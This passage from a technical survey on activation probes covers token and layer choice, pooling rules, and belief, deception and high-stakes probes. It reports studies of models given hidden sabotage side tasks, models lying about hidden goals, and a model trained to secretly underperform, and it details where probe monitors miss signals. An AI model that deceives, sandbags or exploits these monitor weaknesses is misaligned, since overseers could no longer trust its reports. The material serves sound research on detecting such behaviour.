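Reading the answer token instead of the last one raised the AUROC by 2 to 18 points. The signal was strong just after the question, faded as the reply went on, peaked at the answer, and rose again near the end. Even the worst choice in the table was far above 0.5, so in these data, reading the wrong token would have led someone to underestimate the signal but not to miss it. The label is whether the model's own answer is correct, so the study is useful for deciding where to read but provides hardly any evidence about what models know about people.

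The more recent *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) probes exact question tokens, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", as well as exact answer tokens, such as "Columbia". For Noor, the equivalents would be "Noor" and "pitcher" in the question and "oat" in the answer. Probing the question tokens is sensible because Prakash and colleagues traced the pointers for character and object to the corresponding words of the question. Moustafa and colleagues applied a related idea in their best deception probe, which read the model after a follow-up question.

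Answer tokens are harder to find than last tokens. Orgad and colleagues used a language model to pick them out of each reply, and that model can make mistakes. The method also needs a reply that contains an answer. An auditor who suspects that a network is concealing what it knows can't rely on getting one, but can still ask the question and read the activations before the network replies.

### Searching 211,200 sites

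A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 32 × 32 × 200 = 204,800 head sites to probe in a 200-token story. Reading the residual stream after every layer adds 32 × 200 = 6,400, for a total of 211,200. With three codings of the label and two families of probe, the researcher would have to fit 1,267,200 probes. For most datasets, such a sweep isn't well defined, because the 57th token can be a name in one story and a comma in the next.

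Choosing tokens by their role in the story remedies both problems. The following order is a suggestion based on the results above, and no study has tested it as a whole.

1. Append a question about the character's belief, worded identically for positive and negative examples. Then choose eight tokens: the character's name, the words for the two states (here "oat" and "almond"), the end of the sentence about what she saw, the end of the story, the name and the object in the question, and the last token before the answer.
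2. Probe the residual stream at these tokens in every second layer. That makes 8 × 16 = 128 sites.
3. At the two most promising tokens, fill in the other 16 layers, which adds 32 sites.
4. At the same two tokens, probe the individual heads in the eight layers around the best one. This adds 2 × 8 × 32 = 512 sites.

The total is 672 sites, or 0.3% of the full sweep. Larger steps between layers would save little and could skip the signal. The drinks in Llama-3-70B carried an active address for only six of 80 layers, equivalent to two or three in a 32-layer model. A probe may work at more layers than that, because the information can remain at a token after the network has stopped using it. If probing the stream finds nothing anywhere, there are no promising tokens to pursue, so it is worth probing all 1,024 heads at the last token of the question before reporting a failure, and the heads at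 the other seven tokens if the claim is important.

Appending a question tests whether the network can work out Noor's belief when prompted, not whether it does so while reading. That is usually the right test for an auditor who wants to know what a system can do, but it may overstate how much a model keeps track of its user's beliefs during an ordinary conversation.

The more sites a researcher probes, the more likely it is that one scores well by luck. Suppose none of the sites carries any information and the researcher tests each probe on 100 balanced examples. Accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the sites were independent, the best of 1,024 heads would score about 66%, and the best of 211,200 sites about 73%. Neighbouring sites share much of their information, so the real figures would be somewhat lower. GridToM set aside 148 samples for training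 and validating its probes, a quarter of them for validation. If each of those 37 samples counted once, the best of LLaVA-Next-Video's 1,024 heads could reach about 75% by luck. A single high-scoring head would therefore mean little, but GridToM's finding doesn't rest on one head, since many did well.

The usual safeguard is to choose the site using one set of stories and measure its accuracy on another. This removes the inflation from the final score but leaves less data for each step. A researcher can also raise the score required of each site in proportion to the number of sites, but this makes them more likely to miss a weak signal at the right site.

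## Signals spread over tokens, layers and directions

Choosing the best site on one set of stories and testing it on another only helps if a single site holds enough of the signal for a probe to detect. A network may spread a weak signal about a belief across many tokens, several layers, or many directions within one layer. Every probe in a sweep could then score close to chance, even though the combined signal would be easy to detect. Probes that combine many activations can recover such signals, but they tend to need more data or produce more false positives, and they have more capacity to compute the answer themselves.

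### Pooling rules

A probe applied to a whole text needs a pooling rule to turn the activations at many tokens into one score. Let h_j be the activation at token j of a text with n tokens, and let s_j = w·h_j be a linear probe's score at that token.

| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | s_n |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + s_n) / n |
| Maximum | the largest s_j |
| Rolling mean, window T | the largest value of (s_i + … + s_(i+T−1)) / T over all starting points i |
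| Attention | Σ_j a_j (v·h_j), with a_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ_k exp(q·h_k) |
| MultiMax, H heads | Σ_k max_j (v_k·y_j), for k from 1 to H |

In an attention probe, the vector v scores each token and the vector q determines the token's weight a_j. The probe learns both vectors from the labels, and the weights add up to 1. A MultiMax probe learns H scoring vectors, finds the highest token score for each one, and adds up these scores. Here y_j is the activation after it has passed through a small MLP. Some attention probes also start with an MLP and use several pairs of q and v.

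Last-token and mean pooling leave a linear probe linear. Maxima and learned weights turn it into an expressive probe, even without an MLP.

### Ten tokens in a thousand

Suppose a chapter of 1,000 tokens touches on Noor's mistake in only ten of them. The probe's score at every token has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the score averages 4 higher at the ten relevant tokens. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the noise is independent across tokens.

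Ten relevant tokens that each score 4 higher raise the chapter's mean by 10 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.04. The mean over 1,000 tokens has a standard error of 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, so the rise is only about 1.3 standard errors. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the mean detects 14% of such chapters. The maximum detects far more of them, because the highest score in a chapter of pure noise averages about 3.2, while the highest of the ten relevant tokens averages about 5.5.

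The maximum score is less reliable for longer texts because more tokens make a high score from noise more likely. In a book of 100,000 tokens, the highest noise score averages about 4.4. The table shows recall for texts with ten relevant tokens when the researcher adjusts the threshold for each text length to keep the false-positive rate at 1%.

| Length | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 14% | 99% |
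| 100,000 tokens | 1% | 71% |

If the researcher instead keeps the threshold from the short chapters, the maximum gives a false alarm on 63% of the books with no signal.

The maximum also fails when the signal is weak but present in every token. If all 1,000 tokens score 0.2 higher, the mean rises by more than six standard errors and detects the signal in practically every chapter, whereas the maximum detects it in about 2%. A rolling mean is a compromise that works well when the signal is concentrated in one passage. If the ten relevant tokens are next to each other, a ten-token window over them averages 4, with noise of 0.32. If they are scattered, no window rises by more than 0.4, and the rolling mean misses the signal in most chapters.

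An attention probe can learn to give relevant tokens more weight, but a long text can still dilute their signal. Suppose q·h is 7 higher at the relevant tokens than elsewhere, which gives each of them about 1,100 times the weight of an ordinary token. In the chapter, the ten tokens share 92% of the weight, and the pooled score rises by 3.7. In the book, they share only 10%, and it rises by 0.4. A threshold of 2, which works well for chapters, would miss the book. Yet the noise in a book averages out almost completely, so a score of 0.4 would still be far above that of a book without the signal. A lower threshold for long texts would fix these misses.

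In real texts the noise at neighbouring tokens is correlated, so averaging removes less of it than in this example. Tokens that are the same in every text can also dilute a signal. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B. They excluded formatting tokens, which made up 53% of the tokens in one training set, because these tokens diluted the pooled signal.

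### Whole conversations and million-token prompts

Two large comparisons support different pooling rules. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a language model's response could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. The training data were about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o, and the six evaluation sets included medical notes, chatbot conversations and posts about mental health. No text was longer than 4,000 tokens.

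Probes that used attention, mean or softmax pooling were best at detecting high-stakes conversations. Softmax pooling weights each token by its own score, giving a result between the mean and the maximum. The last-token probe did poorly throughout, and the maximum and the rolling mean came close to the best methods only on a set of doctor–patient dialogues with 86 test examples. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The attention probe averaged an AUROC of 0.916, only slightly higher than mean pooling, which did better when there was little training data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a classifier.

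Some of the probe's errors seem to occur because other tokens dilute the signal. A request for help with harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. In another example, the attention probe gave "jammer" a high score but put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes", and classified the text as low-stakes.

McKenzie and colleagues also trained a classifier on word frequencies alone, and it did much worse than the attention probe, so the probe is probably not just relying on a simple list of alarming words. This comparison doesn't measure selectivity, so we don't know how much of the attention probe's small gain over mean pooling reflects information in the network and how much comes from the extra vector it can fit. The label describes a situation and what could go wrong in it, which is related to knowledge about people but much broader.

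In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, including prompts that place one such request among huge amounts of ordinary code. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 prompts, nearly all of them short single requests, and chose the thresholds on other short prompts. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

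| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Linear, maximum of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 0.0% | 44.0% | 8.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 9.5% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
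| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% |

A probe that used the mean missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, although other probes found almost all of them in activations from the same network. Probes that used maxima caught these attacks but raised many false alarms. The version with 20 heads raised an alarm on four out of five harmless prompts, perhaps because each head adds another maximum over a million noisy scores. The results for MultiMax also varied a great deal with the random seed used in training. Attention probes raised no false alarms on long inputs and missed 88% of the attacks, as one would expect from dilution. These figures come from Kramár and colleagues, who nevertheless write that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs.

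Rolling attention was the best compromise among the probes trained on short prompts. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. On long prompts, it did about as well as an ordinary attention probe trained on them. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mainly because the activations didn't fit into the processors' memory.

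Kramár and colleagues give these error rates at fixed thresholds but don't report selectivity. Replacing the attention weights with maxima only after training cut the misses on long attacks from 88% to zero. The missing selectivity hardly matters for that comparison, because a probe can't learn from a change made after its training. It matters more for the gains over linear probes, because the attention and MultiMax probes all had an MLP in front.

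A smaller test on Gemma-2 9B is closer to social knowledge because it included datasets of moral judgements. On one of these, Commonsense Morality, an attention probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for logistic regression. Kramár and colleagues suggest that their probe's MLP may help explain why it did better than attention probes in earlier work. Without a control task, it's again unclear whether the MLP extracted judgements that the network had already computed or computed some of them itself.

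That test also shows how easily a badly fitted probe can miss information in a network. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe with settings they had tuned for much larger probes. It reached only 0.67 on the Virtue Ethics dataset, while logistic regression from an earlier study reached 0.99 on the same model. Someone who had run only the first probe might have concluded that the network lacked the information or encoded it nonlinearly.

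### Many weak directions in one layer

Weak signals along many directions within a layer are less of a problem, because adding up weighted coordinates is exactly what a linear probe does. Let d be the distance between the average scores of positive and negative examples, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If the noise is normally distributed, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A direction with d = 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.64, which is easy to dismiss. Now add up 16 such directions with independent noise. The distance between the averages grows 16-fold and the noise only fourfold, so d becomes 2 and the AUROC 0.92.

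A probe doesn't always find the best weights. A mass-mean probe, also called a mean-difference probe, uses w = μ₊ − μ₋, the difference between the two class averages. With the 16 equal signals, it does as well as any other linear probe. But suppose a seventeenth coordinate varies with the topic of the story, with a standard deviation of 10, and happens to average 2 higher for positive examples. The mean-difference probe gives this coordinate four times the weight of each useful one, because it ignores how much each coordinate varies, and its AUROC falls to 0.61. Logistic regression can learn to give the noisy coordinate almost no weight and stay at about 0.92. The mean-difference probe is popular because it has no weights to fit by trial and error, which makes it less likely to overfit a small dataset, but its failure is weak evidence that no linear signal exists.

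In Mistral-7B, information about the protagonist's belief may be spread over several heads within one layer. The ten best heads for the protagonist label in Zhu and colleagues' study were all in layer 10, and a probe on each was right about 77% of the time. If the probes' errors were independent, a linear probe on all ten heads together could reach about 99%. If the noise in different heads had a correlation of 0.8, it would reach only 79%. The separate probes can't distinguish these cases, so a joint probe would be worth fitting. A control task on the same ten heads would show how much of any improvement came from the joint probe's additional weights.

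Kumar (2026, not the Kumar who co-wrote *Thoughts on Human Models*) measured how many directions a deception probe needs in four sizes of Gemma 3, in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. In the main dataset, a system prompt told the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and the probes read the last token of the response. Kumar computed the principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which they vary most, and trained probes on only the top few. The table gives the probes' AUROC.

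| Directions used | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| All (ordinary linear probe) | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

With one direction, the AUROC falls 0.20–0.40 short of 1, which Kumar describes as a loss of 20–40% of the signal. Because guessing already gives 0.5, the loss is more like 40–80% of the range above chance. With five directions, the AUROC is above 0.90 for every model.

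The table supports a narrower claim than Kumar's conclusion that deception has no single linear direction. The probes in the last row each compute one weighted sum, which is a single direction. The direction that failed was the one in which activations vary most, so the table supports only the claim that the signal doesn't lie along it. Researchers choose that direction without looking at the labels, and it may reflect the topic or length of an answer. The table doesn't show how a mean-difference probe would have done.

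Kumar also looked for a distinct subspace by comparing the main directions of the differences between deceptive and honest activations with those of the same data after random sign flips. No direction stood out in any model. But flipping the sign of a difference doesn't change its square, so if Kumar flipped whole vectors, the flipped data would have about as much variance along every direction as the originals, or more. The test could then hardly detect any structure, so its result is no evidence that the signal lacks structure.

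Keeping only the top components can still be useful when data are scarce. At the 27B model's width, a full linear probe has 5,377 numbers to fit, while a probe on five components has six. But this method discards directions with little variance, and a rarely used piece of social knowledge may lie along them. Five directions were enough for answers under two contrasting system prompts, but that is little evidence of how many Noor's belief would need.

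These probes may have detected the instruction to lie rather than the deception itself. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the right answer despite the instruction, and in the two models where Kumar checked these examples separately, the probes did just as well on them as on actual lies. Kumar didn't measure selectivity, but low selectivity is unlikely to explain the probes' success, because a probe with five weights has little capacity to learn a task by itself. A control task with random labels wouldn't show whether the probe detects the instruction or the deception, because the network represents both.

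Combining directions also doesn't guarantee that a probe works on another kind of deception. In the 27B model, Kumar trained a probe on answers that contradicted the model's own estimated beliefs and tested it on the instructed lies, using the layer that worked best for those lies. The AUROC was 0.298, so the activations contained a signal, but the probe's weights had it reversed for these examples.

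### Combining layers

The same study shows that relying on one layer can be risky. Kumar told the 27B model to answer in styles such as Shakespeare's or a small child's, and tested probes trained only on ordinary answers. On four such styles, a probe at layer 27 averaged an AUROC of 0.485, while a probe at layer 34 trained on the same data averaged 0.921. Adding training examples in four other styles raised the layer 34 average to 0.983. Kumar attributes the initial failure to narrow training data, but by these figures most of the recovery came from changing the layer. Probes at both layers were almost perfect on ordinary answers, so the usual test would not have revealed the problem with layer 27.

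Averaging the scores of several layers is a hedge against picking a bad one. How much it strengthens a weak signal depends on whether the layers share their noise. If k layers each separate the classes by d, and the noise in any two has a correlation of ρ, the average of their scores has a separation of

d · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Probes on six layers, each with an AUROC of 0.64, would reach 0.81 together if their noise were independent, but only 0.65 if the noise had a pairwise correlation of 0.8. The noise is probably highly correlated in the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to the sum of the earlier layers' outputs.

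A probe that reads the layers jointly can cancel this shared noise. Suppose that along some direction, the residual stream at layer 10 contains only a value x, which is unrelated to the label and has a standard deviation of 1. By layer 20 the network has added 0.5 for positive examples, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A probe at layer 10 performs at chance, and one at layer 20 reaches an AUROC of 0.64. Subtracting the layer 10 value from the layer 20 value removes x and leaves a signal five times as large as the remaining noise, which raises the AUROC above 0.999. A linear probe on the concatenated activations can learn this subtraction, but averaging the scores of two separate probes cannot do this. In this example, the layers after 20 receive only the sum of x, the signal and the noise, so the probe could read the signal more clearly than they can.

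In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of probes that combine layers. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model's final response contains a claim the model should know is false, usually because the transcript contradicts it. They trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the network's depth.

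The linear and MLP ensembles fit one probe per layer at a single token and average the scores. The early-fusion covariance probe joins the six activations at each token into one vector and reduces it to 64 numbers. It then computes the mean and covariance of these numbers over the tokens, where the covariance measures how pairs of them vary together. The axial probe is a small transformer whose attention runs first across tokens and then across layers.

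Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes in a set of scenarios called SHADE-Arena, where they gave AI agents a task and an instruction to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The table gives the results for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

| Probe | Tokens read | Parameters | AUROC |
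|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | one, at the end of the answer | 43,000 | 0.89 |
| MLP ensemble | one, at the end of the answer | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| Early-fusion covariance | all of the last question and answer | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Axial | all of the last question and answer | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

The covariance and axial probes beat the MLP ensemble with fewer parameters, so size alone doesn't explain their lead. But they differ from the ensembles in two ways: they read more tokens and process the layers jointly. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference helps, or how much using six layers improves on the best single layer. Kimi K3 was also the exception among the large models. On the others, the four probes scored within 0.05 of each other, and an average of six linear scores was nearly as good as a small transformer.

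The probes' performance in SHADE-Arena was still improving at about 153,000 training transcripts, several hundred times the number of templates in BigToM (200). Few datasets about beliefs or emotions are nearly that large, so for a question about Noor, the linear ensemble is a more realistic choice than the axial probe because it has only as many weights as six ordinary linear probes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compare the detectors by how well they find sabotage and lies, not by their selectivity. That is reasonable for a monitor, but it doesn't show how much the larger probes compute themselves. Suppose, for example, that one token encodes only whether the statement about the pitcher is true (t = ±1), and another encodes only whether Noor saw the swap (s = ±1), each along its own direction. Over these two tokens, the covariance between the two directions is −t·s/4, which is −¼ when Noor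 believes the statement and +¼ when she doesn't. A covariance probe could therefore recover her belief perfectly even if the network had never combined the two facts, while a mean-pooled linear probe would stay at chance. To find out how much of this combining a covariance or axial probe does on real activations, a researcher could train it on the coin-flip control for belief probes, with the names and the statements at separate tokens.

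More expressive probes still failed in some cases. All four did much worse on the smallest models, where the wording of the added question also mattered most. In another test, the probes had to tell whether models with a hidden goal were lying when they denied having it. The axial probe's median AUROC over eight such models was 0.908. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying that it had lied did slightly better, at 0.913. For a model trained to secretly underperform at mathematics, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the text already contained an example of the hidden behaviour. The probe had done poorly without the example because the input didn't bring the goal into the activations.

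## Test inputs that do not call the knowledge up

In Hollinsworth and colleagues' test, an example in the text made a model's hidden goal appear in its activations, although the weights stayed the same. A network may likewise represent people's beliefs while reading some texts but not others. In such context-dependent encoding, the knowledge appears in the activations on some inputs but is missing or takes a different form on the researcher's probing data.

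### Inactive knowledge and local directions

Let k = +1 if a character is mistaken and k = −1 if she is not, and suppose that the activation on input x is

h(x) = g(x)·k·v(x) + everything else

Here g(x) is how strongly the input x calls up the network's knowledge, and v(x) is the direction along which the network writes that knowledge for inputs like x. Depending on the dataset, either one can make a probe miss the knowledge.

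If g is zero on every input in the dataset, the knowledge is inactive and no probe can read it, though an expressive probe may still infer k from other facts in the text. A dataset in which nobody is mistaken is just as useless, because k never varies and a probe cannot learn to detect it. In the extreme case, g is zero on every input anyone tries, and the knowledge exists only in the weights.

If g is large but v differs between kinds of text, the direction is local. A probe trained on texts of kind A learns the direction v_A, and its score on texts of kind B is proportional to k·(v_A·v_B). The score is zero if the two directions are perpendicular, and it has the wrong sign if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

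A probe may work on one dataset and fail on another because the direction it learned was local to the first dataset, or because the second dataset's inputs did not activate the knowledge. Researchers can distinguish these cases by training a new probe on the inputs where the old one failed. The new probe will work if the direction was local, but it will also fail if the knowledge was inactive, in which case only different inputs can help.

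### A model that has only read chemistry

Suppose a company trains a language model only on chemistry, along the lines of the STEM AI proposal, and asks auditors to confirm that the model contains no knowledge of people's beliefs. The auditors have to decide what text to test the model on.

Synthesis procedures are easy for the model to follow, but an instruction like "heat the mixture to 80 °C and stir for two hours" doesn't require it to represent anyone's belief. The auditors also couldn't label such a text, because it contains no one who could be mistaken. Noor's story has a character and labels, but the model may not have encountered baristas or cappuccinos in its training data, and it might fail to work out who did what to the milk. A probe at chance on her story could mean that the model has no concept of a mistaken person, or that it has one but couldn't follow the story.

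Laboratory notes in which one researcher misreads another lie between these extremes. For example:

*Flask 3 holds hexane. On Tuesday Rao replaces the hexane with heptane and records the change on page 12. Lindqvist does not read page 12. She expects the liquid in flask 3 to boil at*

Heptane boils at about 98 °C and hexane at about 69 °C. A network that tracks only the contents of the flask will predict 98, while one that tracks what Lindqvist believes will predict 69. Using her belief therefore helps the network predict the text, which is written in vocabulary the network handles well. In the matching version, she reads page 12 and expects 98. Pairing each version with the statements "flask 3 contains hexane" and "flask 3 contains heptane" gives the same four combinations of oracle and protagonist labels as Noor's story.

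The auditors can use the same notes to check whether the model can read them, by training one probe for what is in the flask and another for whether Lindqvist read page 12.

| Contents of the flask | Whether she read page 12 | Her belief | What the auditors can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| found | found | found | the activations carry her belief, or the probe combined the two facts |
| found | found | not found | the model follows the notes, so inability to read them is an unlikely excuse |
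| not found | either | not found | very little, since the model may not follow the notes |

They should also run the notes through a general language model that is known to track beliefs. If a probe for Lindqvist's belief fails there too, the problem is in the notes or the probe. They should also include notes that mention no people, in which a flask labeled hexane contains heptane. A chemistry model may well learn to track outdated labels, and a probe that works equally well on labels and on Lindqvist hasn't found anything specific to people.

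An example with invented numbers shows how much the inputs matter. Suppose that knowledge the model has would have a 5% chance of showing up on procedures, 30% on Noor's story and 80% on the notes, and that everything else about the probe is perfect. Suppose also that the probe fails 95% of the time on a model without the knowledge. A failure then multiplies the odds that the knowledge is absent by 1.0 for procedures, 1.4 for Noor's story and 4.8 for the notes. Failure on procedures is therefore no evidence of absence, however many procedures the auditors try.

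Someone has to write the notes, which requires judging what the model can follow. Some of the material already exists, because chemists publish corrections of each other's work ("the earlier group assigned the wrong structure"). These corrections are useful to the auditors, but they are also a reason to doubt that a model trained on chemistry papers would be ignorant of human error.

### Belief probes on twelve models

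The workshop paper *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the wording of the input affects belief probes. An extended version, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025), added more controls. Both versions use the BigToM stories and the oracle and protagonist labels, with linear probes on the residual stream at the last token in every layer. The twelve models are from the Llama-2 (7 to 70 billion parameters) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion) families. All three sizes of Llama-2 and one Pythia model appear both as base models, which have only learned to predict text, and after fine-tuning on instructions or human feedback.

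Probes predicted the oracle label with close to 100% accuracy in most models and 95% in the smallest Pythia, which has less than 0.6% of the parameters of the largest. They did much worse on the protagonist label, where the best probes reached about 80% on the base Llama-2-13B and 60% on Pythia-12B. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the gap between these two models to training data, since Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as many tokens.

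Accuracy on the protagonist label rose with model size. They report that it grew with the logarithm of the parameter count in the base models and linearly in the fine-tuned Llama-2 models. The Llama-2 fits rest on three models each, so the shape of the curves is a guess. Fine-tuning helped small models more, adding up to 29 points for Llama-2-7B and 26 for Pythia-6.9B, but almost nothing for Llama-2-70B.

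Bortoletto and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helps models develop representations of other people's beliefs. Context-dependent encoding, in which a model represents those beliefs only for some inputs, would also explain their result. The input is a story followed by a bare statement such as "the milk pitcher contains almond milk". A model fine-tuned to answer questions may judge that statement from Noor's point of view, while a base model may process it as one more sentence. The base model could therefore already have the knowledge but not use it on this input. Researchers could test this by giving the base models a few solved examples first and probing them again.

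The four changes to the input give some support to this explanation.

| Variation | Change to the input | Expected effect | Effect on protagonist probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ten random tokens beside the statement | worse | generally worse |
| Misleading | a second statement, taken from another story | worse | worse in every Llama-2 model |
| Time specification | the statement is said to concern the end of the story | better | generally worse |
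| Initial belief | the story says what the character believed at first | better | better |

Stating the initial belief doesn't reveal the label, because "Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk" is the same whether or not she later sees the swap. The probe still needs information about what she saw. The statement may have helped by prompting the network to represent her belief, which it can then update. Results for the oracle probes hardly changed with any variation, staying at about 95% even with misleading statements. Someone who tested only the oracle probes would wrongly conclude that the wording doesn't matter.

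The controls are weaker than they look. In the 2025 version, Bortoletto and colleagues retrained the probes on randomly permuted labels, found that accuracy was at chance, and concluded that the probes for Llama-2 are selective. For Pythia, accuracy on the real labels was too low to tell. But if every story gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new stories, whatever its capacity. Hewitt and Liang's random tags, by contrast, carried over to the test set. The permuted labels therefore can't show whether a probe works out the belief itself. The other control, used in both versions, restricted the probes to the top 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components. Probes with less than a tenth of the inputs recovered most of the accuracy, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation.

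The models also contained knowledge that their answers didn't show. Llama-2-13B-chat answered both the true-belief and the false-belief version of a story correctly 47% of the time. When Bortoletto and colleagues added one fixed vector to the residual stream, the average difference between activations for right and wrong completions, the figure rose to 91%. The vector was the same for every story, so it couldn't contain the answer to any of them, and the network must have supplied the answers. By contrast, the base Llama-2-7B was right on 44% of true-belief stories, 44% of false-belief stories and 44% of pairs. It was therefore right on both versions of a story or wrong on both, as one would expect if it always picked the same option letter, so its result doesn't show whether it represents beliefs.

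Both papers use a single dataset and models from 2023, so their accuracies are weak evidence of how current models perform. The differences between wordings are more likely to hold for newer models.

### A direction for each wording

Changing the wording can also change which direction a probe learns. The clearest measurements concern a different property, whether a model detects that it is being tested. The usual method is a mean-difference probe contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and wrapped the same tasks in all 36 pairings.

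Two directions from the same wording but different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, so they were practically identical. Directions from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. For a probe that separates its training classes by three standard deviations, with equal noise in all directions, that angle would lower the AUROC from 0.98 on its own wording to 0.79 on another. A weaker probe's AUROC would drop from 0.86 to 0.65.

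More examples don't help, because the probe already has the direction for its own wording almost exactly right. Noël expresses this with a formula for reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. For k wordings and n blocks of tasks,

reliability = M / (M + W/k + T/n + R/(k·n))

where M is the variance between models, W is the variance from models responding differently to different wordings, T is the same for tasks, and R is the remainder. For four sizes of the model Qwen2.5, W was 13.4 times T. With one wording and unlimited tasks, the reliability can't exceed 0.021. With the original tasks and unlimited wordings, it approaches 0.541. The choice of wording even decided whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested, with correlations from −0.99 to +0.94.

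Four models are too few to estimate these variances precisely, and the numbers differed considerably in two other model families, although wording still mattered more than tasks in both. A classifier that only counts words could also separate the test prompts from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993, so the scores may partly reflect the format of the prompts. These results leave open whether models represent being tested, but they show that one probe direction from one wording is a poor basis for saying that models don't. I see no reason why belief probes built the same way would be different.

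Deception probes show a similar dependence. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on the models' activations for statements of fact, half under a system prompt that called for honesty and half under one that called for deception. They varied the prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in how well the probes detected deception outside their training data, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varied, and the layer had only three values on Gemma, so its small share doesn't show that the choice of layer is unimportant.

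### Truth that changes sides during a conversation

A direction can stop working within a single text. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with both possible answers, and trained linear probes on the answer token to tell factual answers from false ones. They then put conversations before the questions.

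In a warm-up test, the user declared an "opposite day" on which every answer should be reversed. After a few exchanges, the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe may simply have learned which answer the model was supposed to give. So Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, forcing it to find a direction that stays correct when the instructions reverse.

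The new probe kept working on general science questions throughout longer conversations, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. In one conversation, the model spoke about the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god, and the probe came to rate false answers about chakras as the factual ones. The model's own accuracy on chakra questions also fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions was still 95%. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and almost absent at 4 billion, so a researcher who checks a method on a small model may miss the problem.

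In another test, the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, and the direction swung back and forth with the speaker. If a probe separates true from false answers perfectly in every turn of such a conversation, but with the sign reversed in half of them, true and false answers get the same mixture of high and low scores over the whole conversation. The overall AUROC is then 0.5, even though the information was easy to read in every turn, so it helps to compute the AUROC separately for each speaker and each stage of a conversation.

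The labels here are closer to the oracle label than to the protagonist label, but the result may still be about characters. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role, and the direction may track what the current character would assert. A science-fiction story told openly as fiction had much less effect than a conversation in which the model had supposedly taken part. If the direction does track the character, a probe for facts and a probe for a character's beliefs may be hard to tell apart in conversations, and each could fail for reasons other than missing knowledge.

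### When a probe fails in a new domain

Researchers often check whether a network has a general concept by training a probe on one kind of social situation and testing it on another. A failure on the new kind is easy to misread. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds.

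The same probes did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lie. In the first, sycophantic lies, the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt asked for dishonest statements, so a true statement went against what the user expected. Yet a probe trained on all the domains did well on every one, including these two. The activations therefore contained the information, but the earlier probes had learned directions that were too specific to their training domains.

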